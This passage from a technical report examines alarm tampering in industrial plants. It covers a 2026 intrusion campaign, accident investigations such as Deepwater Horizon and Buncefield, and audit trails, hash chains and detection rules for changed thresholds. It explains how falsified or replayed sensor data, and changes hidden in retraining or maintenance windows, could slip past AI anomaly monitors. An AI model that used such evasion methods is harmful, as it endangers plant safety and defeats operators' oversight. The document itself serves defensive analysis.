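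The address a connection comes from may reveal an intruder. There is no legitimate reason to program a pumping station in Minnesota from a server rented from a hosting company abroad. But plants also let suppliers connect from outside, and a small utility may not know which addresses its supplier uses. The FBI, CISA and other agencies warn that some service providers depend on internet connections for maintenance and may not know about the attacks. The FBI and EPA add that third parties had set up similar networks for several of the July victims, so a weakness at one customer could exist at many others.

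Timing and work orders can also help identify unauthorised changes. A new file that appears at 03:00 with no matching work order warrants a call to the engineer, although it may come from an emergency repair, which is often done before anyone has filled in the work order.

The federal reports on the 2026 campaign do not describe stolen administrator accounts. The controllers were exposed to the internet, and the intruders could program them from outside. Taking the controllers off the internet, or using a physical switch to block remote programming, would have stopped most of this. An intruder who took over an administrator's session would be harder to recognise, because they would be working from inside the plant's defences, on a familiar computer and under a real employee's name. The same changes would therefore be harder to detect at a better protected plant than they were in the 2026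 campaign.

### Whether an AI monitor would have noticed

The federal advisory does not mention an AI monitor at any victim. Whether one would have helped depends mainly on where the false data entered. Suppose an intruder disables the reactor's alarm at 160 °C and the real temperature rises to 170 °C:

| What the intruder changes | Operator's display | What the AI monitor receives | Would the monitor report a fault? |
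|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm logic only | 170 °C | 170 °C | Probably |
| Alarm logic and the display | 150 °C | 170 °C | Probably |
| Alarm logic and the temperature that the controller sends out | 150 °C | 150 °C | Only if other measurements contradict it |
| Alarm logic and all related measurements | 150 °C | 150 °C, with matching flows and pressures | Probably not |

In the first two cases, the monitor is a real safeguard if it runs on a separate computer, because it has its own threshold and disabling the controller's alarm logic does not affect it. If it is a small model on the controller itself, a replacement project file could remove it along with the alarm.

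The advisory establishes that the intruders falsified displays, but not whether other systems received the same false values. Many plants feed their displays and their historian from the same server. If an intruder falsifies the values on that server, an AI monitor that reads from the historian receives the same false values that the operator sees.

In the third case, detection depends on how good the forgery is. The crudest forgery is a constant reading of 150.0 °C. A person might find this suspicious, because real readings fluctuate, but many AI monitors would not flag it. A chi-squared detector, for example, gives a very low anomaly score to a constant reading that is close to its prediction. Catching the forgery requires a separate check for readings that vary too little. Even that check may fail if the historian discards changes smaller than half a degree, because a healthy sensor can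 then look constant too.

A recording of normal operation, as in Stuxnet, is more convincing because it contains realistic fluctuations and, if the intruder recorded all the sensors together, the measurements agree with one another. But the recording does not respond to events. If an operator opens the cooling valve and the reported temperature stays the same, a monitor that also receives the valve command should give a high score. During steady running, when there are few commands, there may be nothing to contradict the recording for hours.

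An intruder who understands the process can calculate false readings that respond as real ones would, as Azzam and colleagues' simulated attacker did with a single measurement. More training data would not solve this, because the monitor would be receiving data that match those of a healthy plant.

### What independent measurements would add

A measurement is independent if an intruder cannot falsify it with the same access used to falsify the others. A temperature probe with its own display and alarm, and no connection to the plant's network, is independent, whereas a second probe connected to the same controller as the first is not, because an intruder can change both readings by altering one project file.

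The independent measurement need not be of the same quantity. Suppose that in normal running, with the reactor at 150 °C, its coolant enters at 24 °C and leaves at 36 °C. The heat that passes into the coolant is roughly proportional to the difference between the reactor's temperature and the coolant's average temperature. If T is the reactor's temperature and r is the coolant's rise in temperature, then at a constant flow:

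r = 0.1 × (T − 24 − r/2)

The factor 0.1 makes r equal 12 °C when T is 150 °C. At 170 °C, r is about 13.9 °C, so the coolant leaves at almost 38 °C. A separate thermometer on the outlet pipe would then give a reading too high to match a display that still showed 150 °C, whatever the intruder had done to the controller.

The method is not very sensitive. With the reactor at 155 °C, the coolant leaves only about half a degree warmer than normal, a difference that might be within the error of an ordinary thermometer. A change in coolant flow would also shift the result, so the plant needs an independent flow measurement or a wide margin. With a margin of 1.5 °C, the check would not trigger until the reactor reached about 166 °C, which is above the original alarm at 160 °C but below the trip point of 175 °C.

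An AI monitor could make this comparison continuously if the independent reading reached it by a route that the controller's programming software cannot alter. The monitor's configuration needs the same separation, because an intruder could otherwise use a single administrator account to alter the controller, the link from the second thermometer and the monitor's decision threshold.

Separate equipment also costs money, drifts and needs calibration, which will limit how many measurements a small water utility can duplicate. The best ones to duplicate are those that directly show a dangerous condition, such as the level in a tank that can overflow or the chlorine in water leaving the plant. For a freezer, a battery-powered thermometer with its own buzzer would be enough, as long as somebody is there at night to hear it.

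## Accidents after staff disabled or loosened alarms themselves

Plant staff also switch off or loosen alarms themselves to get on with the work. Official investigators have examined such changes after several accidents, and they have often been more cautious than the headlines about how much the missing alarm mattered.

### Fourteen hours without alarms at a gas well

On 22 January 2018 a gas well in Pittsburg County, Oklahoma, blew out and caught fire, killing workers who had no safe way out of the driller's cabin. Drilling crews fill a well with a fluid called mud, whose weight keeps gas in the rock. If more mud comes out than the crew pumps in, gas is probably entering the well, so the rig had alarms for the volume of mud gained or lost and for its flow.

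CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), from the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found that the driller turned off the entire alarm system at 6:30 the evening before. The next morning the day driller turned it on for 20 seconds and then off again. Otherwise it stayed off for the 14 hours before the blowout. The stored thresholds also differed from the policy of the drilling contractor, Patterson-UTI:

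| Alarm | Company policy | Setting on the rig |
|---|---|---|
| Mud gained or lost | ±5 barrels, and never beyond ±10 | −40 and +15 barrels |
| Flow | ±5% | 5% (low) and 49% (high) |

The looser setting could have hidden at least one sign of trouble. During one operation the mud pits gained 14 barrels, mostly after the driller had reset the reading, and he told investigators that he had not noticed the gain. If the system had been on, an alarm set at 5 barrels should have sounded, but one set at 15 would not have.

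The driller could change the alarm settings without anyone's approval. CSB's *Status Change Summary Pason Systems (Pryor Trust R15)* describes a monitor on which he could adjust thresholds, silence single alarms or deactivate the whole system. Patterson-UTI had a management-of-change policy but used it mainly for equipment. The company gave drillers no guidance on adjusting alarms when they moved from drilling to other work, such as pulling pipe out of the well.

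CSB's investigators concluded that the alarm system would have been ineffective even if it had been on, because most of its alarms during those hours would have been unrelated to the gas, and they did not blame the blowout on the silent alarms. They called nuisance alarms a "plausible" reason for switching the system off but said the real reason was unknown. In its press release, however, CSB calls nuisance alarms the likely reason and says that the lack of critical alarms contributed to the workers' being unaware of the gas. The two accounts are consistent only if "critical alarms" means those that a better system would have had.

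### The bypassed interlocks at Bayer CropScience

Investigators considered a bypass much more important in the explosion of 28 August 2008 at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two employees died, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors, according to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The vessel that exploded was used to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. An interlock was meant to keep methomyl out until the vessel held clean solvent at a minimum safe temperature, but the heater was too weak to reach that temperature. Operators defeated at least two interlocks, fed methomyl into the cooler vessel and let the heat from its decomposition raise the temperature the last few degrees (CSB, 2009). This made it easier to add too much methomyl, which could start a runaway reaction.

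On the night of the accident, operators had also not filled the vessel with heated solvent first, an omission the interlock was meant to catch. In its announcement of the final report, CSB called the intentional overriding of the interlock a principal cause. The report also lists poor training on a new control system, faulty or missing equipment and temporary changes that nobody had evaluated. In testimony published by CSB, the board's chairman, John Bresland, told a House committee that managers and engineers knew of the longstanding practice of bypassing the interlock.

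This interlock correctly blocked the feed because the vessel was too cold, and the proper remedy was a stronger heater. An AI monitor that gives high scores at every start-up may likewise be detecting a real defect in the equipment. If so, raising the decision threshold to stop the reports would hide the defect without fixing it.

### What was inhibited on Deepwater Horizon

Eleven people died after gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010. That July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that its general alarm had been "inhibited" because managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms (Claims Journal, 2010). He had discovered that the alarm was inhibited about a year before he testified, according to Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, a reprint of a Los Angeles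 Times story. He was told that the wish came from the rig's installation manager down.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) makes the narrower finding that certain gas detectors were set to show gas on a control panel without sounding an alarm. In any case, someone in a control room had to sound the general alarm by hand.

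Several gas alarms reached the bridge that night, but the crew did not sound the general alarm as their procedures required. Nobody shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas, and the officer on watch had not been trained on when to do so. The inhibited detectors therefore explain little of what went wrong on the bridge. The investigators were also unsure how many detectors were out of action. They wrote in their summary that a number "were" bypassed or inoperable, but in their conclusions they wrote only that the detectors "may have been".

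A less well-known bypass, on the control panel for the blowout preventer (the set of valves that seals a well), could have mattered more. The panel sat in an enclosure filled with pressurised air to keep gas away from its electrical parts, and it was supposed to lose power if the pressure fell. Opening the panel's doors also cut the power, so the crew bypassed the shutdown. A crew member had told the chief electrician that the panel had run this way for five years, and that the company's other rigs did the same. A spark in the panel could have ignited gas that got inside, but the investigators could not establish what ignited the explosion.

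The remark about the fleet is hearsay. If it is true, many rigs ran for years with the same bypass and did not explode, which helps explain why crews thought the bypass was safe. It also means accident reports cannot show how dangerous a bypass is in an ordinary year, because they leave out the rigs where nothing happened.

### Buncefield, where anyone could change the alarms

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The official report, *Buncefield*, found that all control room staff could change the alarm settings on the tank measurement system. This was a weakness in access control, but the report found "no indication that it had any bearing on the incident".

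The alarms failed because the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., and its reading stayed below all three alarm thresholds while the real level rose. A separate high-level switch should then have stopped the flow, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off, unknowingly disabling the switch.

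The supervisors' use of their alarms was closer to a loosened threshold. Each of the eight supervisors treated the alarm levels differently. Sometimes they let a tank fill past the "high" alarm and, when storage was short, past the "high-high" alarm too. They had no written procedure for when this was acceptable. Operators of an AI monitor could do the same by ignoring every score below 0.9, and the threshold of 0.8 in the configuration file would then have little effect.

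Later versions of the depot's measuring system could raise an alarm when the level in a tank did not match the amount of fuel going in. Such an alarm could have caught the stuck gauge, which an alarm on the level alone could not.

### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

In the AI example, a test car with an automated driving system made by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

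Uber had built a one-second delay called "action suppression" into the software. It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more abrupt change in braking than a set limit. During the delay, the software held back from braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the human operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

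| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 seconds | The software places her in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up at the road |
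| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. Removing the delay alone might not have saved the pedestrian, because the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. By 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late to avoid her within those limits, so without the delay the operator would have heard the same alert one second earlier. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when this can only make a collision less severe.

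Volvo's collision-avoidance system was also off, because it was designed to turn off while Uber's system was being tested. According to *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision*, an article on Cars.com, Uber said it did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

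These were authorised design choices, so an auditor who compared the running software with the approved version would have found no difference. An engineer can give an AI monitor the same kind of delay for the same reason, by requiring five high scores in a row before it reports a fault, although reactor operators may have minutes to react and a car has only seconds. Whoever approves that delay needs to know what will protect the plant in the meantime. Uber relied on a human operator, but the car gave the operator no signal that it was delaying its response.

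### Why frequent alarms lead to looser settings

Alarm rates on some drilling rigs are too high for anyone to take each alarm seriously. A 2017 conference paper quoted in the CSB's report on the Oklahoma blowout found that a modern offshore rig typically gives its driller between 6,000 and more than 50,000 alarms a week, or one every 100 seconds to one every 12 seconds. A driller who needed ten seconds to read and dismiss each alarm would spend 139 of the week's 168 hours on 50,000 of them. According to the paper, even one alarm a minute is unacceptable under recognised alarm standards.

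These figures are for offshore rigs, so they do not give the rate at the Oklahoma well, which was on land, but they do show why a driller might switch off all the alarms. The benefit is immediate. Raising the threshold on the reactor's monitor likewise cut false alarms on the first day, but might not cause the monitor to miss a blockage for months. The harm may also fall on someone else, as in Oklahoma, where the night driller turned the alarms off and the well blew out on the day driller's shift.

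Staff also bypass protections that interfere with production, which can be a stronger motive than annoyance at false alarms. Bayer's operators wanted to start a unit whose heater was too weak, and Buncefield's supervisors were short of storage. Staff would therefore still have reasons to bypass genuine alarms even if a plant eliminated every false one.

### Audits of the settings actually in use

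After people had died, the CSB compared the rig's alarm settings with company policy, in effect auditing a single rig. Establishing the settings was difficult because they came from internal developer logs kept by the rig's data supplier, which had never tried to compile such a record before and warned that it might be inaccurate. A plant whose supplier hosts its AI monitor could have the same difficulty finding out which decision threshold was in force on a particular night.

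According to the U.S. Coast Guard, an audit for BP seven months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion found that two gas detectors and seven fire detection devices did not work. The panel in the driller's cabin also showed several active faults and an override of the fire and gas system. The faults had made the system inoperable, and neither the driller nor the assistant driller on duty knew about them.

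Other inspectors had reported no problems. In July 2009 the Coast Guard examined the rig and recorded its fire systems as satisfactory, but Coast Guard files do not show exactly which systems the inspectors tested. ABS, which certified the rig's hull and machinery, surveyed it in September, the same month as BP's audit, and made no findings about its ability to prevent a fire or explosion. Inspectors can confirm that a plant has the right detectors without noticing that someone has inhibited them. To find inhibited detectors, an auditor has to read the settings in use and preferably ask the operators what they think those settings are.

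### Whether stricter procedures would drive changes out of sight

Many of these changes were reasonable when staff made them. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, published by the shipping news site gCaptain, defends inhibiting the detectors on the grounds that smoke in a welding shop or steam from a shower can set off a sensor, and that the bridge still sees the warning. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the presidential commission on the accident criticised the lack of a system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

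Strict procedures could therefore backfire. A driller who needed a form and a signature for every alarm change, in work that changed several times a shift, would be tempted to make the changes and skip the form. Buncefield offers some support for this. The depot had an electronic defect log, but the supervisors did not use it properly, and the operations manager did not know that the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors also handed over to the next shift in their own unpaid time, which gave them little reason to write more down.

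Managers knew about the best-documented bypasses. Bayer's managers and engineers knew the interlocks were bypassed, and by Williams's account the leaders of Deepwater Horizon wanted the alarm inhibited. They could have insisted on a repair or a formal review, but for years they did neither. Procedures could plausibly lead staff to hide their changes, though none of these investigations tested this. The more obvious failure at Bayer and on Deepwater Horizon was that a temporary bypass could continue indefinitely without anyone having to decide again whether to keep it.

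### Suppression that expires and that everyone can see

A time limit forces that decision. For example, an operator might be allowed to suppress the reactor's alarm at 160 °C for at most 12 hours, after giving a name and a reason. The alarm then comes back unless somebody renews the suppression. Renewing it takes a few seconds, so operators have little incentive to avoid the procedure. Under the same limit, keeping the blowout preventer panel's bypass in place for five years would have taken about 3,650 renewals. Long before that, the count would have shown that the panel needed a different design. At Bayer, a similar count would have drawn attention to the heater.

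Making suppressions expire will not help much on its own if the alarm really is a nuisance. The day driller in Oklahoma turned his alarms off again after 20 seconds, and he would probably have renewed a suppression just as quickly. CSB recommends "state-based" alarms for such cases. The driller selects the current operation on the screen, and only the alarms relevant to it are active. For example, the alarm on the mud pits would be off while the pits were not in use.

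CSB says that this could have led both drillers to leave the system on, which is a reasonable guess but has not been tested. It also adds a setting that drillers can get wrong, since one who forgets to change the selected operation will have the wrong alarms active. The drilling contractors' association has since published guidance on state-based alarms, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary IADC (Pryor Trust R14)*. CSB's *Status Change Summary Pat UTI (Pryor Trust R8)* (2022) records that Patterson-UTI chose not to write a single document on its approach to alarms, and told CSB in December 2021 what it had done instead.

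People also need to know when an alarm is suppressed. Uber's delay was limited to one second, but the operator could not tell when it began. At Bayer, the monitors for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, were out of service during the start-up. Emergency staff presumed they were working and said that none of the gas had escaped. On Deepwater Horizon, the driller did not know about the override, even though it was displayed in his cabin among several other faults. A more reliable method is to read out every active suppression at the shift handover and have the incoming operator accept or cancel each one.

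The same rules can apply to an AI monitor. Suppose maintenance work on the cooling line will cause false alarms all weekend. An engineer could raise the decision threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, but someone would have to remember to lower it on Monday. If the engineer instead mutes the reports until Monday morning, the threshold stays at 0.8 and the reports resume automatically. The monitor should keep calculating and storing its scores during the mute, just as the inhibited detectors still sent their readings to a panel. If the engineer later proposes 0.9 as a permanent threshold, reviewers can check which of the muted reports were false and whether any real fault scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

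## Audit trails and the detection of changed settings

Reviewers can judge a threshold change only if the plant has a record of it. Investigators lacked a complete record after the incidents at Oldsmar and at the Oklahoma gas well. An audit trail prevents such gaps if it records every change and the people making the changes cannot alter it. Comparing the running settings with the approved baseline can catch changes that the audit trail never recorded.

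### A complete record of one change

Suppose a control engineer has approval to raise the reactor's alarm threshold from 160 °C to 162 °C but types 172 °C by mistake. A complete record would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 14:25:08 | Matching the change to a shift and a login session |
| Person | Engineer 27, own account | Knowing whom to ask |
| Workstation | Engineering station 2, control room | Telling a local change from a remote one |
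| Setting | Reactor 1, high-temperature alarm, threshold | Telling the threshold from the delay and the deadband |
| Old value | 160 °C | Restoring the setting |
| New value | 172 °C | Working out how much warning the operators have lost |
| Reason | Sounded 40 times last week at 160 to 161 °C | Checking the explanation against the alarm history |
| Approval number | 0417 | Finding the approval form, which allows 162 °C |

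The mistake appears only when someone compares the new value with the approval form. Software can do this automatically if the form stores the approved value as a number rather than in a paragraph of text.

The control software can fill in the first six fields by itself. The engineer has to supply the reason and the approval number, so either could be wrong or invented. A reason such as "tuning" is of little use because nobody can check it.

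The plant's clocks also have to agree. Suppose somebody uses a supplier's remote session, open from 14:20 to 14:40, to change a threshold at 14:25. If the controller's clock is ten minutes slow, the change is recorded at 14:15, before the session began, and suspicion falls on the control room staff.

### What an AI monitor adds to the record

An alarm threshold of 160 °C means the same thing from one year to the next, but a decision threshold of 0.8 has a meaning only for a particular model. The record of a change to an AI monitor therefore needs more fields:

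| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Training data | January to March | January to April |
| Decision threshold | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Rule that produced the threshold | 99.5th percentile of scores in normal running | Unchanged |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.86 would by itself make the monitor less sensitive, but if version 4.3 gives every reading a slightly higher score, the monitor may report the same faults as before. Reviewers can check this by running the plant's stored faults through both versions, and they should also record the result. If the model had stayed the same and someone had moved the rule to the 99.9th percentile, the rise would have reflected a decision to report fewer faults.

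CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps. Investigators can use this log to check for changed settings without relying on the configuration file. If the alarm threshold is meant to be 0.8 and the log shows that the monitor reported nothing when a reading scored 0.85, then either the threshold in force was not 0.8 or a delay or mute was active. At one reading a minute, the log grows by about 526,000 scores a year, which takes up little storage.

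CISA also describes a second layer of monitoring, in which a simple statistical check looks for outliers in an AI system's output. Its example is a system that predicts equipment downtime. At the reactor, this check would flag a month in which the monitor's fault reports fell from 20 to 3. The cause could be healthier equipment or a higher threshold, and the audit trail should show which.

### Protecting a log from the administrator

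An administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account, can often delete the log entry that records a change. Al-Muntaser, Mohamed and Tuama (2023), in *Real-Time Intrusion Detection of Insider Threats in Industrial Control System Workstations*, note that companies reduce this risk by storing logs on a remote server and verifying them cryptographically.

The remote server helps only if someone other than the plant's administrator controls it. The administrator should be able to send entries to it but not change or delete them. A small plant with one administrator might use a server run by its parent company or an outside firm.

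Write-once storage gives similar protection without a second administrator. It allows new entries but prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting old ones for a fixed period, such as five years. Neither measure helps if the administrator switches off logging before making the change. The software can make such a gap visible by numbering its entries and sending one every minute, even when nothing has happened.

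Chained hashes make edits to an audit trail detectable. A hash function computes a code from a text, and the code changes if any character in the text does. In a chain, the software computes each entry's code from that entry and the previous code, so every code depends on all the earlier entries.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Multiply the previous code by 31, add the new threshold, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from a code of 500. Suppose an administrator raises the alarm threshold to 170 °C for one night, puts it back to 160 °C in the morning, and then edits the second log entry to read 160 °C:

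| Log entry | Original codes | Administrator edits only the text of entry 2 | Administrator also corrects the code of entry 2 | Administrator recalculates the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold set to 160 °C | 705 | 705 | 705 | 705 |
| 2. Threshold set to 170 °C (edited to 160 °C) | 91 | 91, but should be 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 3. Threshold set to 160 °C | 987 | 987 | 987, but should be 677 | 677 |
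| Result of checking the chain | Consistent | Error at entry 2 | Error at entry 3 | Consistent |

As the last column shows, anyone who can rewrite every entry from the edited one onwards can produce a chain with no errors. The forgery can be detected only if somebody else has a copy of the original code, 987, and notices that the chain now ends in 677. Deleting the most recent entries would also leave a consistent chain, and an outside copy of the latest code would reveal that too.

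The outside copy can therefore be very small. A supervisor could write the latest code in the shift book, or the software could send it to another company every hour. An administrator could still rewrite anything that happened since the last copy, so hourly copies leave at most an hour of history open to forgery. (Real hash functions produce much longer codes. With the toy version, anyone with a calculator could find a different entry that gives the same code.)

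A hash chain makes later edits to a log detectable, but it doesn't show whether the entries were true when the software wrote them. If an intruder changed a threshold using an engineer's account, the log would name the engineer and the chain would still verify.

### Comparing running settings with the approved baseline

Comparing the settings now in use with the approved baseline does not rely on the log, so it also works when someone has replaced a whole project file.

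After the 2026 intrusions into US controllers, the FBI, CISA and other agencies advised plants to use the manufacturers' integrity-checking tools and to compare the running program with known-good logic by eye. They recommended including reusable logic blocks and the input and output configuration in the comparison. An altered input configuration could make a controller misread a sensor even if every threshold stayed correct.

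The agencies also advise plants that have had an intrusion to check the controller's project file before turning the physical switch that blocks remote programming, because turning it locks in whatever file the controller holds at that moment. Backups need the same check before anyone restores them, and the agencies advise keeping them offline.

An offline baseline is hard for an intruder to alter, but it goes out of date. If a plant approves ten alarm changes a month and updates its offline copy every six months, the running settings may differ from the copy in 60 places. A reviewer who has matched 60 differences to approved changes may not look closely at a 61st that nobody approved. Updating the baseline after each approved change avoids this, provided that someone other than the person who makes the changes updates it.

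If comparisons run every Monday, an unauthorised change lasts an average of three and a half days before one can detect it. The comparisons would miss a change made on Tuesday and reversed on Friday, although the audit trail should contain both edits.

For an AI monitor, the baseline has to cover the fingerprint of the model file, the decision threshold or the rule that produces it, and the scaling, averaging and delay settings that can have the same effect as changing the threshold. A monitor that retrains every month needs a new baseline every month. An insider could use the retraining to hide an unauthorised change, because reviewers expect the fingerprint to change.

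### MITRE's rules for detecting changed alarm settings

MITRE's catalogue entry on altered alarm settings covers changes that hide an attacker's presence from operators or prevent a response to a dangerous situation. It lists seven protective measures, including user authentication, lists of approved computers and network separation. All seven limit who or what can reach the alarm settings, but none checks whether an engineer with proper access had approval for a particular change.

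A companion page, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Modify Alarm Settings* (2025), which MITRE revised on 13 October 2026, gives four rules for spotting such changes as they happen. In general terms, they look for these events:

- A network-management command changes an alarm threshold and comes from outside the approved management network.
- An account other than the alarm system's own edits the file of thresholds on an alarm server.
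- A computer that is not on the approved engineering list sends a new threshold or deadband beyond the safe range, and no operator acknowledges it.
- A program other than the recognised alarm software changes thresholds on an operator's display or alarm server, with no operator session to explain it.

Under all four rules, the event causes an alert only if the plant cannot attribute the change to an authorised source for that target and function. The change must also either fall outside an approved maintenance window or lack a matching change record. Where the data allow, MITRE also asks for evidence that the change affected the device, its configuration or the process.

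| Who changes the threshold | Attributable to an authorised source? | In an approved window, with a matching record? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control engineer with approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier doing an approved job on an unlisted laptop | No | Yes | No |
| Control engineer without approval | Yes | No | No |
| Intruder in a stolen engineer's session | Apparently | No | No |
| Unknown computer, with no approval | No | No | Yes |

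MITRE's condition can greatly reduce false alerts because it requires both a missing record and an unlisted source. Suppose a large plant makes 200 alarm changes a month. Engineers on the approved list make 190 of them, but 30 of these have no matching record, mostly because someone did an emergency repair and filled in the form later. A supplier makes nine more from an unlisted laptop during approved work, and the last comes from an unknown computer and has no matching record. A rule that alerted on either a missing record or an unlisted source would produce 40 alerts. MITRE's condition would produce one, which staff would probably investigate properly.

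If an insider changed a threshold that month, the change would be among the 30 without a record and would cause no alert. However, MITRE ties authorisation to a specific target and function, so an engineer who maintains pumps but edits a reactor's alarms could still trigger an alert. A plant could also read the wording more strictly and treat engineers as authorised only when they have approval for the specific change, but MITRE probably means a standing permission, because the separate condition about change records would otherwise add almost nothing.

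Loosening the condition would bring back the false alerts, and security staff cope with a flood of alerts no better than operators do. A plant could instead keep MITRE's condition for immediate alerts and send the 30 unexplained changes to a slower review. That is about one a day, few enough for someone outside the engineering team to ask each engineer what happened.

Each plant also configures the rules with its approved sources, the locations of its alarm thresholds and the safe range for each threshold. If the documented safe range for the reactor's alarm runs up to 170 °C, the rule about unsafe values will not flag a change from 160 °C to 169 °C, even if it comes from an unlisted computer. An administrator who widens the range, or adds a computer to the approved list, makes a rule less sensitive without changing an alarm threshold. The approved baseline should therefore include these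 settings too.

None of the four rules mentions AI monitors. The rule about threshold files would be the easiest to adapt, since an AI monitor's decision threshold is also stored in a file. But a data scientist who changed the threshold through the usual deployment software would be using the expected account, so the adapted rule would not raise an alert. MITRE gives no detection or false-alert rates for any of the rules.

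### Tests of anomaly detection in two laboratory plants

Tests of commercial products offer some evidence that software can detect changes to control logic. McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on two laboratory plants at NIST for *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*. In one, two robot arms loaded and unloaded simulated machine tools. The other combined a real PLC with a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, which has 41 sensors and 12 actuators and is the same test model that Azzam and colleagues attacked.

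The researchers installed four products, one at a time. Two compared network traffic with a recording of normal traffic. A third ran small programs on the plant's computers to look for changes in the computers' configuration and behaviour. The fourth used a historian (a database of process readings) to check readings against set limits. The researchers then staged anomalies, and the products detected events in all 16 classes tested, including unauthorised changes to PLC logic and firmware (the controller's built-in software).

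The result is encouraging for detecting replaced project files, but it doesn't show how well the products would perform in a working plant. The findings include successful detections but not false-alarm rates. McCarthy and colleagues also tested the products in different scenarios, and say no useful comparison between them is possible. None of the 16 classes was specifically a changed alarm threshold.

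To simulate the arrival of an unauthorised device, the researchers unplugged their own engineering laptop while one product recorded normal traffic, then reconnected it afterwards. The product raised an alert because the laptop was not in the recording. If the laptop had stayed connected, its presence would have counted as normal. An insider usually works from a computer that the product has already recorded as normal, so detection has to depend on what the computer does.

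The historian-based product detects readings outside its limits, so someone who can loosen those limits can prevent it from detecting abnormal readings.

NIST's later *Protecting Information and System Integrity in Industrial Control System Environments* (2022) combined anomaly detection with file-integrity checking, change control, user authentication and lists of permitted software. It again used a manufacturing cell and a chemical process in the laboratory. Combining these methods makes sense because a file check can detect an edit that produces no unusual network traffic, and change control provides the list of approved edits to compare it with.

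### A test of file monitoring on engineering workstations

Al-Muntaser and colleagues tested file-integrity monitoring on its own. Their software uses a remote station to store a hash and a modification time for each important file, such as the alarm display configuration. When a monitored file changes or disappears, the operating system immediately triggers a check, so the software doesn't need to scan every file on a schedule. The hash is needed because an intruder can easily fake a modification time.

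The test covered 100 scenarios on Windows workstations, some of them virtual. The results table, which abbreviates the middle rows, lists 99 intrusions that the software detected and one harmless change that caused a false alarm. The apparent 99% accuracy comes from a test that was easy in one respect, since the software reports every change to a monitored file and was therefore unlikely to miss many intrusions. With only one harmless change, the test also provides almost no evidence of how many false alarms a plant would get.

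Al-Muntaser and colleagues expect false alarms mainly during authorised work and let staff inhibit alerts while an approved change is in progress. This is sensible, but an insider could exploit it. If an engineer has approval to edit pump logic between 14:00 and 15:00, an unapproved edit to an alarm threshold in the same hour may not trigger an alert. Inhibiting alerts only for one file and one expected result would reduce this risk.

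The method also misses changes that don't alter a monitored file. Someone who sends a new threshold directly from a workstation to a controller's memory may leave the workstation's files unchanged. The method suits AI monitors better, because the decision threshold and the model are normally stored in files. However, monthly retraining would trigger an alert each time, and staff would have to check each new model rather than get used to dismissing the alerts.

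### Proving that a detector ran as agreed

A regulator may want to know whether a water company is still using the agreed threshold, while the company may not want to hand over its operating data. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the numbers used.

The detector is a version of the chi-squared detector, and the method works as follows:

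1. The company commits to a trained model and a fixed threshold. A setup step builds both into the calculation to be proved, and produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. As the detector runs, the company saves the data it will need for proofs. For each stretch of readings, it publishes a hash of the model's starting state and a hash of its final state.
3. The regulator asks for proofs covering a particular period.
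4. The regulator checks each proof, and also checks that every stretch starts from the state in which the previous one ended.

If the company had secretly raised the threshold, its proofs would fail when checked against the regulator's key. The hashes would not match if it had replaced an hour of unfavourable data with data from a quiet hour. A legitimate change to the model needs a new setup and a new key, so the company cannot make one without the regulator finding out.

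Ramanan and colleagues tested the system on two datasets from industrial control systems, using ten-minute periods with an attack partway through. The system detected attacks about as well with the proofs as without them. Each proof took roughly 50 to 80 seconds to produce on a computer with 16 virtual processors and 100 GB of memory. Checking a proof took less than 1.5 seconds in almost all cases.

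The proofs are too slow for continuous use. If a plant takes one reading a second and each proof covers 16 readings, a ten-minute period needs 38 proofs. At about 73 seconds each, one after another, they would take about 46 minutes. This delay is acceptable for an audit after an incident, and the ordinary detector still raises alarms immediately.

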